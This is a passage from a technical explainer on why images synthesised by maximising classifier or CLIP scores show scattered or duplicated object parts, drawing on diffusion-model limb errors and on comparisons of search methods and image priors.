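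Generated images can thus support correct predictions about photographs, especially when there are several and people check them against real examples. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, under which a viewer can be right about particular units but has no guarantee of being right. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

However, none of these experiments tested whether the arrangement of parts matters. Someone shown a jumble of snouts, ears and brown fur can correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a bus. The jumble is then informative about which parts the channel detects, but the correct choice is no evidence that the channel responds to those parts wherever they are.

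### Accepting an incoherent image

If an image of scattered pepper pieces gets a very high score for "bell pepper", the classifier can give that label without a whole pepper in the image, as with the coloured static. This is certain even if the image takes an unnatural path through the network, because the score is the network's output.

The classifier may still be able to distinguish the pieces from a whole pepper. For example, a classifier's "bell pepper" score might rise by 5 for every patch of shiny skin and by another 12 if the patches form a complete outline. A photograph of one pepper with four visible patches would score 32, and the same pepper cut up and rearranged would score 20. But loose pieces pack together more tightly than whole peppers, so an image might fit eight patches with no complete outline and score 40.

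A search on this classifier would correctly produce the scattered pieces. Yet more than a third of the ordinary photograph's score comes from arrangement, so rearranging the pepper would lower its score sharply. A second classifier with no bonus for the outline would also give the scattered image 40, and a search on it would generate the same image. Only comparing each classifier's scores for whole and rearranged peppers would show the difference between them.

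Forcing a classifier to choose a label also hides what it can distinguish. An ImageNet classifier has no label for "pieces of pepper in the wrong places", so "bell pepper" may be the best of its 1,000 labels. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* points out that people in its experiments were limited in the same way, because they had to match strange synthetic images to a fixed list of labels. They often chose the same labels as the networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled the choice of images and labels. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. A person who guesses "bell pepper" from a patch of glossy green can still tell that the picture contains no whole pepper.

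## What the score rewards, in theory

Photographs of bell peppers usually show intact peppers, so a network trained on them might be expected to give intact peppers its highest scores. Probability theory gives a reason to doubt this. The probability that an image x occurs as a photograph and has the label y splits into two factors:

`p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)`

The first factor, p(x), is the probability of the image. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of the label given the image. A classifier estimates only p(y|x), and it doesn't need to represent how likely the image is.

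Suppose a classifier gives the label "bell pepper" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a whole pepper and 0.99 for an image of loose pieces. If the whole pepper is a million times more likely to occur as a photograph, its p(x, y) is far higher, but a search that uses only p(y|x) will move towards the loose pieces.

Nguyen and colleagues describe feature visualisation as an incomplete version of a search that uses both factors:

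`x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise`

The first gradient makes the label more probable, the second makes the image more like a photograph, and the noise adds variety. A search without an image prior leaves out the second gradient, which amounts to assuming that all images are equally likely.

The penalty R(x) in the basic procedure approximates −log p(x), often very crudely. For example, a penalty on large pixel values amounts to assuming that each pixel's value independently follows a bell curve. Shuffling a photograph's pixels would not change this penalty, so it carries no information about how they are arranged. Search methods that add a learned prior have a much better p(x), but it comes from outside the classifier.

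### What the labels leave undetermined

The labels determine which differences between images matter. Take a classifier that only has to separate beagles from bassets, and suppose the two breeds are equally common. Bayes' rule gives the ratio of their probabilities:

`p(beagle|x) / p(basset|x) = [p(parts|beagle) / p(parts|basset)] × [p(arrangement|parts, beagle) / p(arrangement|parts, basset)]`

Eyes above a nose are as typical of beagles as of bassets, so the second ratio is 1 for an intact head. A nose above the eyes is equally rare in both breeds, so the ratio is 1 for that head too. The layout that all dogs share therefore cancels out, and a perfect classifier would be equally confident about both heads. Ear position does affect the result if the breeds differ in how high the ears sit, but only as a clue to the breed.

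Less cancels with 1,000 labels. For example, having eyes above a nose might help to separate dogs from fur coats, although the presence of eyes and a nose, in any arrangement, already mostly separates them.

The argument shows that training on labels does not require a classifier to favour coherent objects, though real classifiers may still be sensitive to how parts are arranged. Jumbled dog heads hardly ever occur in the training data, and if p(x) is zero, the ratio p(x, y)/p(x) that defines p(y|x) is zero divided by zero. No answer is correct for such an image, so the network's response depends on how it generalises from its training photographs.

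Training constrains the raw class score even less. Adding 5 to all 1,000 scores leaves every probability unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The scores could therefore share a component that rises or falls with the coherence of the image, without affecting how well the network classifies photographs. A search that maximises a raw score would increase this component too, even if that made the image less coherent.

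The same reasoning applies to backgrounds. A plain wall that is equally common with every label doesn't change the probabilities, so nothing in the search favors drawing the wall or keeping it clear. Suppose each piece of boat in the image multiplies the odds of the label "speedboat" by 10. With 1,000 equally common labels, the odds start at 1 to 999. The probability is about 50% with three pieces, 99% with five and 99.99999% with ten.

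If the search maximises the probability, the last five pieces add almost nothing to it. But each piece raises the class score by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, provided the other scores stay the same, so a search that maximises the class score can keep raising it by adding pieces to any empty background. Water may also raise the score, so p(y|x) alone does not separate plausible scenery from debris. A photograph of a sky full of boat parts is improbable, which means a low p(x) but not necessarily a low p(y|x).

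These figures treat each piece as independent evidence. In a real photograph, a second piece of the same boat adds little evidence beyond the first, and a well-calibrated classifier would give it less weight. Whether a network does so for images unlike any photograph again depends on how it generalises.

### A face on a grid

An invented example shows how pooling can give a high score to a jumble of facial features. An image is divided into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell is empty or contains one eye or one mouth. An eye detector responds with 10 in every cell that contains an eye and with 0 elsewhere, and a mouth detector does the same for mouths. Like InceptionV1, the network averages each channel over the whole image. The class score for "face" is the sum of the two averages.

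A face with two eyes and one mouth scores (20 + 10)/49, or about 0.61. Moving the mouth above the eyes or into a corner does not change the score. A grid with an eye or a mouth in every cell scores 490/49 = 10, about 16 times as much as the face.

With max pooling, the network takes the largest response in each channel, so the face scores 10 + 10 = 20. So does every other image with at least one eye and one mouth. Repeating parts no longer raises the score, but neither does putting them in order, or even adding a second eye.

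Another detector, for "eyes above mouth", covers 3 by 3 cells. It outputs 10 if there are eyes in the two top corners, a mouth in the middle of the bottom row and nothing in the other six cells. The table shows what each kind of detector contributes to the score.

| Image | Eyes and mouths, average pooling | Eyes and mouths, max pooling | "Eyes above mouth", average pooling | "Eyes above mouth", max pooling |
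|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small face | 0.61 | 20 | 0.20 | 10 |
| The same three parts, scattered | 0.61 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Four separate small faces | 2.45 | 20 | 0.82 | 10 |
| An eye or mouth in every cell | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The new detector can distinguish a face from its scattered parts. But under average pooling, one face contributes 10/49 to the score and four contribute 40/49. The score therefore favours a crowd of correct faces, because the detector checks coherence only within a 3-by-3 window. Fused faces score even higher. If neighbours share an eye, two rows of three faces fit on the grid and trigger the detector six times. Each window that triggers it contains a correct face, so the detector cannot detect the fusion.

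If all three channels have equal weight, four separate faces score 160/49, about 3.3, and the full grid scores 10. The four faces outscore the grid only if the arrangement detector has more than nine times the weight of each other channel. Like the pepper classifier with a bonus for a complete outline, this network can detect arrangement and still give its highest score to a jumbled image.

The toy network omits several things that might favour a single whole object. Real detectors vary in how strongly they respond, and an eye detector deep in the network may respond more strongly to an eye in a face than to an eye on its own. Some weights are negative, so patterns typical of other labels can lower the score. The receptive fields of late units also cover much of the image, and in some networks all of it, so one unit could respond to the layout of a full-sized face and only weakly to a small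 copy. Only tests on real classifiers can establish how much these things matter.

### How much a classifier accepts

One such test measures the variety of images that a network confidently assigns to a single label. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled these images by running the usual search from random noise and stopping once the label's probability passed a threshold (0.8 for ImageNet).

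They then estimated the number of dimensions along which the samples varied, using a formula called the participation ratio:

`dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)`

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions in the space of all images. Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3 dimensions. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

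An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. The set of images that an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted had more than 130,000 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs of one ImageNet class. The 130,000 figure is a lower bound, because the estimate was still rising as the researchers added samples.

CLIP gave a similar result, although it learned from captions. The researchers required a similarity of 0.6 between image and sentence, about twice the level that photographs typically reach. For sentences such as "a photo of a bedroom", the set of accepted images had over 135,000 dimensions. A string of random letters, used as a control, gave a statistically indistinguishable number. The samples looked like noise in both cases.

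Adding dimensions generally makes vastly more images possible. If each dimension allowed two values, 20 dimensions would allow about a million images. With 130,000 dimensions, the number of possible images would have more than 39,000 digits. If all images are equally likely in advance, as in a search without a prior, the few that resemble photographs are a negligible share of those the classifier accepts.

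Salvatore and colleagues also give a geometric reason why a search from noise stops so soon. The squared difference between two random images averages 1/6 per pixel value. If a flat set has d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, its nearest point can match a random image in d directions but not in the other D − d. The expected squared distance from the image to the set is therefore at least (D − d)/6. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, D is 3,072, so this minimum falls from 510 for a set with 10 dimensions to 2 for a set with 3,060. Their full estimate, which also allows for the limited size of the set, falls less steeply, from about 500 to about 50.

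The figure of 130,000 partly reflects the starting images. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is the full 150,528. If the search barely changes each noise image before it crosses the threshold, the samples will have nearly the same ratio, whatever the rest of the accepted set looks like. This may also be why the random letters gave the same result as real sentences. The measurement is strong evidence that almost any noise image has an accepted image close to it, but weaker evidence about the shape of the whole set.

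However, the starting noise doesn't fully determine the result. The researchers applied the same method to 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks ranged from an ordinary classifier to highly robust ones. The set of accepted images had about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for photographs. The search had to move further from the noise when the set had fewer dimensions.

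Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks. In one network that classified 71% of test images correctly under attack, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and their sets had 80 to 140 dimensions. Another network classified 43% correctly under attack, but its sets had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions and its samples still looked like noise.

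Even so, dimension does not measure coherence. Suppose a set contains every image with the same realistic eye somewhere on a grey background. The eye's two coordinates are enough to describe any image in the set, yet no image shows a face. The samples from robust ImageNet networks may be a real example. As the number of dimensions fell, distinct textures and parts of objects began to appear, which is an improvement on static but doesn't show that the parts were arranged correctly.

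A set with 130,000 dimensions may include every photograph of a whole pepper, but its size does not show whether those photographs score higher than images of scattered pieces. The sampling could not show this either, because it stopped at the threshold instead of looking for the highest score. The experiment therefore explains why a search without a prior finds static better than it explains why a search with a prior finds scattered parts.

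### Limb errors without a classifier

Diffusion models approximate p(x), the factor that classifiers lack. Training them to remove noise amounts to training them to estimate the gradient of log p(x) for images with varying amounts of noise, and they generate a picture by following this gradient from pure noise. They are still notorious for drawing extra fingers and limbs, which suggests that the absence of p(x) is not the only cause of malformed bodies.

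In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by fine-tuning a model on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. In 11% to 16% of the images it generated, depending on the sampling method, the hand was clear enough to count its fingers but had the wrong number.

More careful sampling did not reliably help. With one fast method, increasing the steps from 25 to 100 reduced the share of blurred or deformed hands from 18% to 11%, but wrong finger counts rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. A much slower method with 1,000 steps still produced the wrong number of fingers in 11% of images. Even networks trained directly on correct hands can still get the number of fingers wrong, so the absence of a label for hands can't be the only reason networks draw them badly.

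*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) offers an explanation based on how little of the image each pixel depends on. It starts from the fact that a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly from a finite set of photographs could only reproduce those photographs. At every step, each photograph would pull the noisy image towards itself, more strongly the more likely it is that the noisy image came from that photograph. The closer the image gets to one photograph, the more that photograph's pull dominates, until the image becomes a copy.

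A convolutional network can't compute these pulls exactly, because its receptive fields are limited and its filters are the same at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best approximation possible under these two restrictions. Apart from a rescaling, the pull on a pixel is

`pull = Σ W × (centre of training patch − pixel) / noise variance`

where the sum runs over every patch of every training image. The weights W add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(−d²/(2 × noise variance)), where d is the distance between the training patch and the patch around the pixel. Each pixel therefore moves towards the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. Pixels far apart can move towards different photographs.

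Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A perfect model would generate only those two images. The local version can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3-by-3 patch around it. The result is a mosaic that is correct in each patch but arbitrary as a whole, like the crowd on the grid.

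To test the theory, the researchers gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. On four collections of small images, the median r² for the best-matching network was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that only copies its training images reached 0.42 to 0.68 for the same networks. The formula has no trained weights, but the researchers adjusted its patch width at each step to fit the network, so the close match is not a prediction from first principles alone.

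The best patch width shrank as the noise disappeared, falling below about 5 pixels late in the process, in images around 30 pixels wide. At that stage, a region turning into a trouser leg depends only on the few pixels around it, so the number of other legs has no immediate effect on it. On a collection of clothing images, both the formula and the trained networks produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes.

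Quanta Magazine reported that the same mechanism causes extra fingers. This is plausible but untested, since none of the four collections consisted of hands. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) offers another explanation. The true gradient changes abruptly between separate groups of training images, but a network learns a smoothed version of it, so it generates images that fall between the groups. An image between two hand poses might then have an extra finger. Both explanations could be right, and both depend on the network failing to learn the exact gradient.

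### How far apart parts can influence each other

If small patches cause these errors, a network that combines information from further apart should make fewer. Kamb and Ganguli found some evidence of this for faces. They compared two convolutional networks on face images 32 pixels wide. In one, each output pixel could depend on an area at most 17 pixels wide, and in the other it could depend on the whole image. The second network produced better-structured faces. A version of the theory that gives each position in the image its own set of training patches predicted these faces better, with a median r² of 0.90 instead of 0.85. This version suits faces because eyes and mouths appear in roughly the same places throughout the collection.

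However, the second network did not use position in this way on the other collections, so a wide receptive field alone does not produce this behaviour. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the photographs, not the convolutional design, determine which pixels influence each other. They compared trained networks with the best linear method for removing noise, which depends only on how pixel values vary together in the training set. On varied photographs, both relied mainly on nearby pixels. On centred photographs of faces, the networks also used correlations between distant pixels, for instance across the two eyes. The researchers could also create arbitrary long-range patterns of influence in a network by imperceptibly changing its training images.

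This would explain why *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) found a similar dependence on local patches across different image diffusion models. It also suggests why hands are harder to generate than centred faces, though Lukoianov and colleagues did not test hands. The number of fingers never changes, but their positions vary so much that the colour of one pixel poorly predicts the colour of another several centimetres away on the hand.

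Attention layers connect distant regions more directly, because each position combines information from all the others, weighted by how relevant they appear to be. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network that has these layers, the median r² was only 0.77. Most often, the network seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the formula predicted.

*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect with images of 4 by 4 pixels. Each image paired four colours in one of three ways, such as red with green and blue with yellow, and each quadrant contained one of those pairs. A generated image was consistent if all four quadrants followed the same pairing. A convolutional network whose filters covered one quadrant at a time produced consistent images 11% of the time, compared with 5% for randomly chosen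 pairs. Adding one attention layer raised this to 64%. The layer clearly made distant regions more consistent, but over a third of the images still broke this simple rule.

### Limits of the comparison with classifiers

Diffusion models also produce limb errors, so these errors don't require a classifier, but that doesn't establish why a search on a classifier goes wrong. A diffusion model pulls each small region of its picture towards patches from the training images, which keeps the region realistic. A classifier has no such pull, so a search without a prior can end in static.

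Distant regions may also be less independent in a search on a classifier. On the 7-by-7 grid, the gradient at one cell depends only on the detectors that cover it, so separate regions develop independently. In a real classifier, a late unit can cover most of the image, so what appears in one corner can change the gradient in another. Even for diffusion models, the theory is hard to use to predict which objects will come out malformed. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) notes that the formula is simple in concept but needs an explicit sum over every patch in the training data.

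Whether the errors add or remove parts may help to tell the causes apart. Kamb and Ganguli's networks drew trousers with too few legs as well as too many, as one would expect if regions develop without coordination. A class score that averages over the image rewards extra copies, so its errors should mostly be additions. When Addepalli and colleagues extended their search, the number of lemurs grew from two to four, which fits the averaged score better than a lack of coordination.

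## Changing the search while the classifier stays the same

When a new search produces a more coherent image, that image must also score higher than the old one on the same classifier to be evidence that the old search was at fault. Researchers have changed the search in many ways and produced better images, but they have rarely reported whether the scores rose.

### Why pixel-by-pixel search produces fine patterns

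The checkerboard in the gradient comes from filters whose positions overlap unevenly. Suppose a filter covers three neighbouring pixels and moves in steps of two. Adjacent positions share one pixel, so every second pixel lies under two positions and the others under one. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position covering it. If all the contributions are equal, the gradient along a row runs 2, 1, 2, 1, and the values in a two-by-two square are 4, 2, 2 and 1. Max pooling makes the gradient more uneven still, because only the position with the largest response in each pooling window passes the gradient back.

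Treating each pixel separately makes this worse. Darkening a whole sky requires thousands of pixels to change in the same direction, and each changes only as much as its own small gradient moves it. A fine pattern doesn't require distant pixels to change together, so it can raise the score before any broad shape has formed.

### Smoothing, shifts and better starting points

The oldest remedy is to smooth the image between rounds by blurring it or reducing its total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels. *Feature Visualization* points out that smoothing also weakens real edges. Another remedy is to shift the image by a random amount before each round, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact alignment with the filters.

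Neither random shifts nor smoothing reliably removes repeated parts. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues found that random shifts made images crisper but left the duplicated fragments and unnatural colours. The duplicates are unsurprising, since shifting an image doesn't change how many objects it contains. Very heavy smoothing produced a single centred object, but it was blurry.

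They used this to design a centre-biased search. It starts with heavy smoothing, then reduces the smoothing over three phases of 150 rounds each while enlarging the canvas and mostly changing pixels near its middle. A further 30 rounds sharpen only the centre. For "milk can", the search produced one can instead of several. But the method works partly by leaving the outer pixels alone, so we can't tell from this result whether more cans around the edge would have raised the score.

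Another approach, the Fourier parameterisation, describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and changes the strength and position of each wave instead of the pixels. Each wave spans the whole image, so changing one alters distant regions together. The search also rescales the waves so that fine ones no longer dominate. Every image is still available and has the same score as before, but the search takes a different route through them. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new route leads to a different peak in the score or just reaches the same one sooner. Scores were still rising slowly after very long runs, so published images may come from searches that stopped before reaching a peak.

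The starting image also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the photographs for each label into ten groups of similar images, averaged the 15 most typical photographs in a group, and started the search from that blurry average. The average for one group of milk cans had a vague brown area, which the search turned into a table under the can. The object sometimes came out much smaller than its outline in the average, so the search was not simply tracing the starting image.

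They also started the search from single, unaltered photographs. From two photographs of ostriches, the search redrew the birds completely, and both results contained more than one ostrich. The search began at coherent images, so difficulty reaching them can't explain these results. Something in the procedure must have favoured leaving them. The score is the most likely cause, although smoothing and random shifts also altered the picture. From photographs of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, however, the search produced a whole pepper, though an unevenly coloured one. The score can evidently favour a complete object in some cases.

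### MACO and VITAL

MACO, a 2023 method, restricts the Fourier description further. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the strengths at those of a typical photograph and lets the search change only the phases. This excludes ordinary static, in which the fine waves are too strong. But the placement of edges and objects still depends entirely on the search, because the phases determine it.

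*VITAL* compared MACO with three other methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One of them, DeepInversion (2020), raises the class score while keeping statistics of the network's responses close to those for real images. The comparison includes the Fréchet Inception distance (FID, where lower is better), which measures how much the average and spread of a network's responses to generated images differ from those for photographs.

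| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterisation | 21% | 7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29% | 13% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 59 |
| Correctly classified photographs | – | 69% | – |

ResNet-50 rejects most of the images in the first two rows, even though the search raised the classifier's score for exactly those labels. This is probably because the search in this comparison never scored the whole image, only random crops that averaged about a quarter of the image's size. For every small crop to look like a tiger, the image has to contain many tigers, so some of the repetition in these pictures may come from the cropping and not from the classifier.

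VITAL records how strongly each channel responds across 50 photographs with the chosen label. Instead of maximising a score, it then adjusts the image until the channel's responses have a similar distribution. Suppose a channel that detects eyes has responses of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 at four positions in the generated image, while in the photographs they are typically 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs them by rank, so the strongest response stays at 0.9 and the other three have to fall almost to zero. This removes the surplus eyes even if they would have raised the class score.

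Sorting discards position, however, so the eye channel limits the number of eyes but not their location. Only deeper channels with wide receptive fields can constrain location. *VITAL* reports failures consistent with this, including trouble with complex spatial arrangements, an ambulance that viewers found hard to interpret, and a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

The photographs contribute much of what makes these images recognisable. Adding 20 photographs of other things to the reference set reduced the share of images that CLIP labelled correctly from 67% to 47%. ResNet-50, the classifier under study, still gave the intended label to 99.9% of the images.

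### Direct Ascent Synthesis

A search can also produce scenes without consulting any photographs. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated images from CLIP by writing each image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

`image = ½ + ½ tanh( P₁ + … + P₂₂₄ )`

P₁ is a single colour spread over the whole image, and P₂₂₄ has a separate value for every pixel. The other layers have resolutions in between. The program enlarges every layer to 224 by 224 and adds them up, and the tanh function keeps the summed pixel values in the range from black to white. The search changes all the layers together to make CLIP's numbers for the image resemble its numbers for a caption.

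Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why this works, but the formula explains part of it. Changing P₁ changes all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If brightening each pixel would help slightly, the small gradients add up, and P₁ brightens the whole image 50,176 times as fast as a pixel-by-pixel search would. If the gradients form a checkerboard of equal pluses and minuses, they cancel, and P₁ doesn't change. Broad changes therefore have a large advantage over fine ones.

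P₂₂₄ alone could still produce any image, including static, so the layers contain no information about what a castle or a volcano looks like. That information has to come from CLIP.

The researchers generated three pictures to show what each part of the method does. Changing pixels directly gave the usual noise-like pattern. Random shifts, added noise and an average over three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers gave a natural-looking image. The difference is large, but the comparison used one picture per condition, judged by eye. The researchers also report that the strength of the waves in a generated image falls off with frequency as it does in photographs. This isn't evidence that the image is coherent, because the measurement ignores phase, so scattered parts can have the same balance of broad and fine waves as a whole object.

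The method takes only 100 steps, each using 32 shifted and noisy copies of the image. A single CLIP model is enough, but some CLIP models gave bad results for no reason the researchers could find.

The layers did not solve everything, because Fort and Whitaker also used text to correct the results. For a set of national flags, they maximised

`s(flag) + 0.6 s("cohesive single subject") − 0.3 s("multiple exposure") − 0.3 s("Optical Character Recognition")`

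where each s is the similarity between the image and that text. The last term stops CLIP from rewarding images that spell out the name of the object. They used the "multiple exposure" term in their main gallery as well, to prevent several images from being stacked on top of each other.

These additions would be unnecessary if an image already needed one coherent subject to score well on the plain caption. If they work, CLIP must respond differently to a single subject than to a stack of them. It would then have the relevant information even though a high score on the plain caption doesn't require a single subject, as the *not required* explanation predicts. The paper does not compare pictures made with and without the two phrases, though, so their effect could be small. They might also remove translucent overlays without improving the arrangement of parts.

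### Implicit inversion of CLIP

*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method and reports scores for it. The method stores the image in a small neural network that takes a position and returns the colour there, and the search changes this network's weights instead of the pixels. The network's early layers carry gradual changes of colour across the image, and its deeper layers carry fine detail. The search runs for 400 steps and concentrates on the early layers before moving to the deeper ones, so colours appear first, then shapes, then textures.

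Unlike Direct Ascent Synthesis, the full method draws on photographs during the search:

- It starts from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the requested one. The small network learns this photograph in a way that makes the picture stable when its weights change slightly.
- CLIP's numbers for captions and for images occupy slightly different regions. The program finds the rotation that best carries captions similar to the request onto their photographs, then applies it to the requested caption.
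- A realism term keeps CLIP's numbers for the image close to a weighted average of those for similar photographs.

On 10,000 captions, the method reached an FID of 72.5, compared with 161.8 for Direct Ascent Synthesis with one CLIP model and 121.6 with three. GLIDE, a diffusion model, reached 12.2. The researchers then removed parts of their method and tested each version on 1,000 captions.

| Version | FID | Similarity to the caption |
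|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 |
| Without the coarse-to-fine schedule | 185.1 | 30.5 |
| Without the stabilised start | 121.0 | 43.0 |
| Without the rotation | 111.3 | 46.4 |
| Without the realism term | 119.7 | 49.5 |

The last two rows follow the paper's text. The paper's table labels both versions as also lacking the coarse-to-fine schedule, but removing that schedule alone raised the FID to 185.1, so the labels are hard to reconcile with the numbers. The table may have other errors, since the paper gives the same FID of 107.1 for a run of only 40 steps, in which the similarity was just 17.8.

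Taken at face value, the results show two kinds of defect. The coarse-to-fine schedule improved both realism and similarity. Without it, stripes appeared early and persisted, and the search ended at a lower score. The stripes therefore come from a failure of the search, as the *not reached* explanation predicts.

By contrast, duplicated objects appeared in images that were less coherent but scored higher. Removing the realism term produced duplicates of small objects and raised similarity to the caption from 38.8 to 49.5. Removing the rotation also raised similarity and produced busier images with some duplicates. A more thorough search for the highest score would therefore probably not remove the duplicates.

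The evidence from the rotation is weaker, because without it the search directly optimizes the quantity in the last column. The realism term is a fairer test, but the duplicates might still accompany the higher score without causing it. Erasing the extra objects and scoring the images again would settle this. An older method that changes pixels directly had the highest similarity in the comparison on 10,000 captions (61.4) but poor image quality (an FID of 140.1).

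The method makes structural errors even with a great deal of help. D'Orazio and colleagues started it from a blurred copy of a photograph and gave it CLIP's numbers for the original. It recovered the scene and the identity of the people, but details in faces and buildings came out distorted or displaced. They attribute these errors to the fact that many different images produce nearly the same CLIP numbers.

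This experiment could show which explanation is right, because the original photograph is a coherent image that matches its own numbers perfectly and so gets the highest possible score. If the distorted face matches almost as well, CLIP's score barely depends on the difference between the two images. If it matches much less well, the search stopped too early. The paper shows the generated images but doesn't give the similarities needed to tell which is the case.

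A larger canvas also seems to lead to more copies of the subject, as with the ostriches. When the researchers doubled the canvas's width and height, a picture of a monastery on a cliff gained a second building.

### Generators trained on photographs

The strongest priors restrict the search to images that a second network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, used a generator that had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from CaffeNet's responses to them. Their method, DGN-AM, searches for a list of responses, called a code, from which the generator draws an image with a high class score:

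`code* = argmax [ score(G(code)) − λ‖code‖ ]`

G is the generator, and the penalty λ‖code‖ discourages extreme codes. The generator and classifier stay fixed.

Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers gave highly repeated fragments, while codes from its later, fully connected layers gave much more coherent objects. The researchers suggest that each number in a convolutional code affects a small region, so the search has to adjust the regions separately without determining how many robins the picture contains. A number in a fully connected code can affect the whole picture. Convolutional codes also contain many more numbers, which could make the search harder.

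Generators for the earlier layers reconstruct photographs more accurately, so they can draw whole objects. Given the code for a photograph of one robin, such a generator would draw one robin. The repetition arose because the class score did not lead the search to such a code.

The better generator still drew the faces of humans and other animals poorly when the target was a unit inside the network. Its images were also worse when the classifier was GoogLeNet or ResNet instead of CaffeNet, the network whose responses it was trained on. The researchers also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its target and how recognisable it was. If coherent images were just the ones with higher activation that weaker searches miss, images that activated the target more strongly should tend to be more recognisable.

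DGN-AM's images for one label also tended to share a composition. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they nearly all showed a close-up against a green background, much like the nine training photographs with the highest scores. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, added a learned prior on the code to get more variety:

`code(t+1) = code(t) + ε₁ [R(code) − code] + ε₂ ∂log p(label|G(code))/∂code + noise`

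R is a network that restores damaged codes, so R(code) − code points towards more typical codes. In the best version, the program computes R(code) by generating an image from the code and passing it through the network that produces codes. Many of the images were nearly photorealistic and varied in composition. Using R moves the method closer to a sampler for p(x, y), the joint probability of image and label, and makes it harder to tell what the classifier contributed.

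### What the prior contributes

A generator trained on photographs of whole robins could draw a whole robin even if the classifier's score depended only on red feathers. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this by keeping the generator and changing the classifier's training. They cut every ImageNet photograph into quarters and rejoined the quarters in random order. They then trained a network on both the original and the scrambled photographs, with 1,000 labels for each set. Images generated for the ordinary labels often showed coherent objects, while those for the scrambled labels showed cut-up ones.

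The generator therefore does not force every image to be coherent, and a class score can carry some information about arrangement. But this network had to distinguish scrambled photographs from intact ones, which an ordinary classifier never has to do. It could also have done this by detecting the straight seams between the quarters, without learning much about how a robin's parts are arranged.

In another experiment, they chose five labels that gave poor images, such as blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs: "school bus", "cup", "Irish terrier", "tabby cat" and "hartebeest". They moved each label's canonical photographs, which show the whole object in a typical pose, to a new label, then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 labels. The new labels gave a complete bus with wheels and windows and a terrier standing on its feet, while the old labels still gave fragments and unusual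 views.

The researchers conclude that the original images were poor because the training photographs varied so much. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 4% of the terrier photographs were canonical, compared with 31% for "table lamp" and 49% for "brambling" (a finch), which both gave good images. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because "cup" and "joystick" had nearly the same share of canonical photographs (18% and 19%), but only "joystick" gave good images.

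The network may also have produced whole terriers because the new labels, unlike the old ones, required it to distinguish a whole terrier from a close-up of its fur, not because its examples were more uniform. Either way, the generator was the same for both sets of labels, so the change in coherence came from the classifier. The evidence covers five labels, and the researchers judged the images by eye.

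A stripped-down version of implicit inversion serves as a partial control for CLIP. It starts from random weights and drops the rotation and the realism term, so no photographs enter the search. Its FID was 92.7, compared with 72.5 for the full method and 161.8 for Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model. It therefore kept about three quarters of the full method's improvement over Direct Ascent Synthesis without using photographs. Its similarity to the caption was also higher, at 46.9 against 38.6 for the full method.

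The control is partial, because the small network still favours smooth images and the coarse-to-fine schedule still applies. FID is also an imperfect measure of the quality in question, because it relies on an image classifier's responses. If classifiers are insensitive to arrangement, FID may be too.

When the method uses a starting image, that image influences the arrangement. D'Orazio and colleagues deliberately started from the wrong picture, for example a lake when the caption asked for oranges in a bowl. CLIP still made the subject match the caption, but the lake affected the colours and the positions of the objects.

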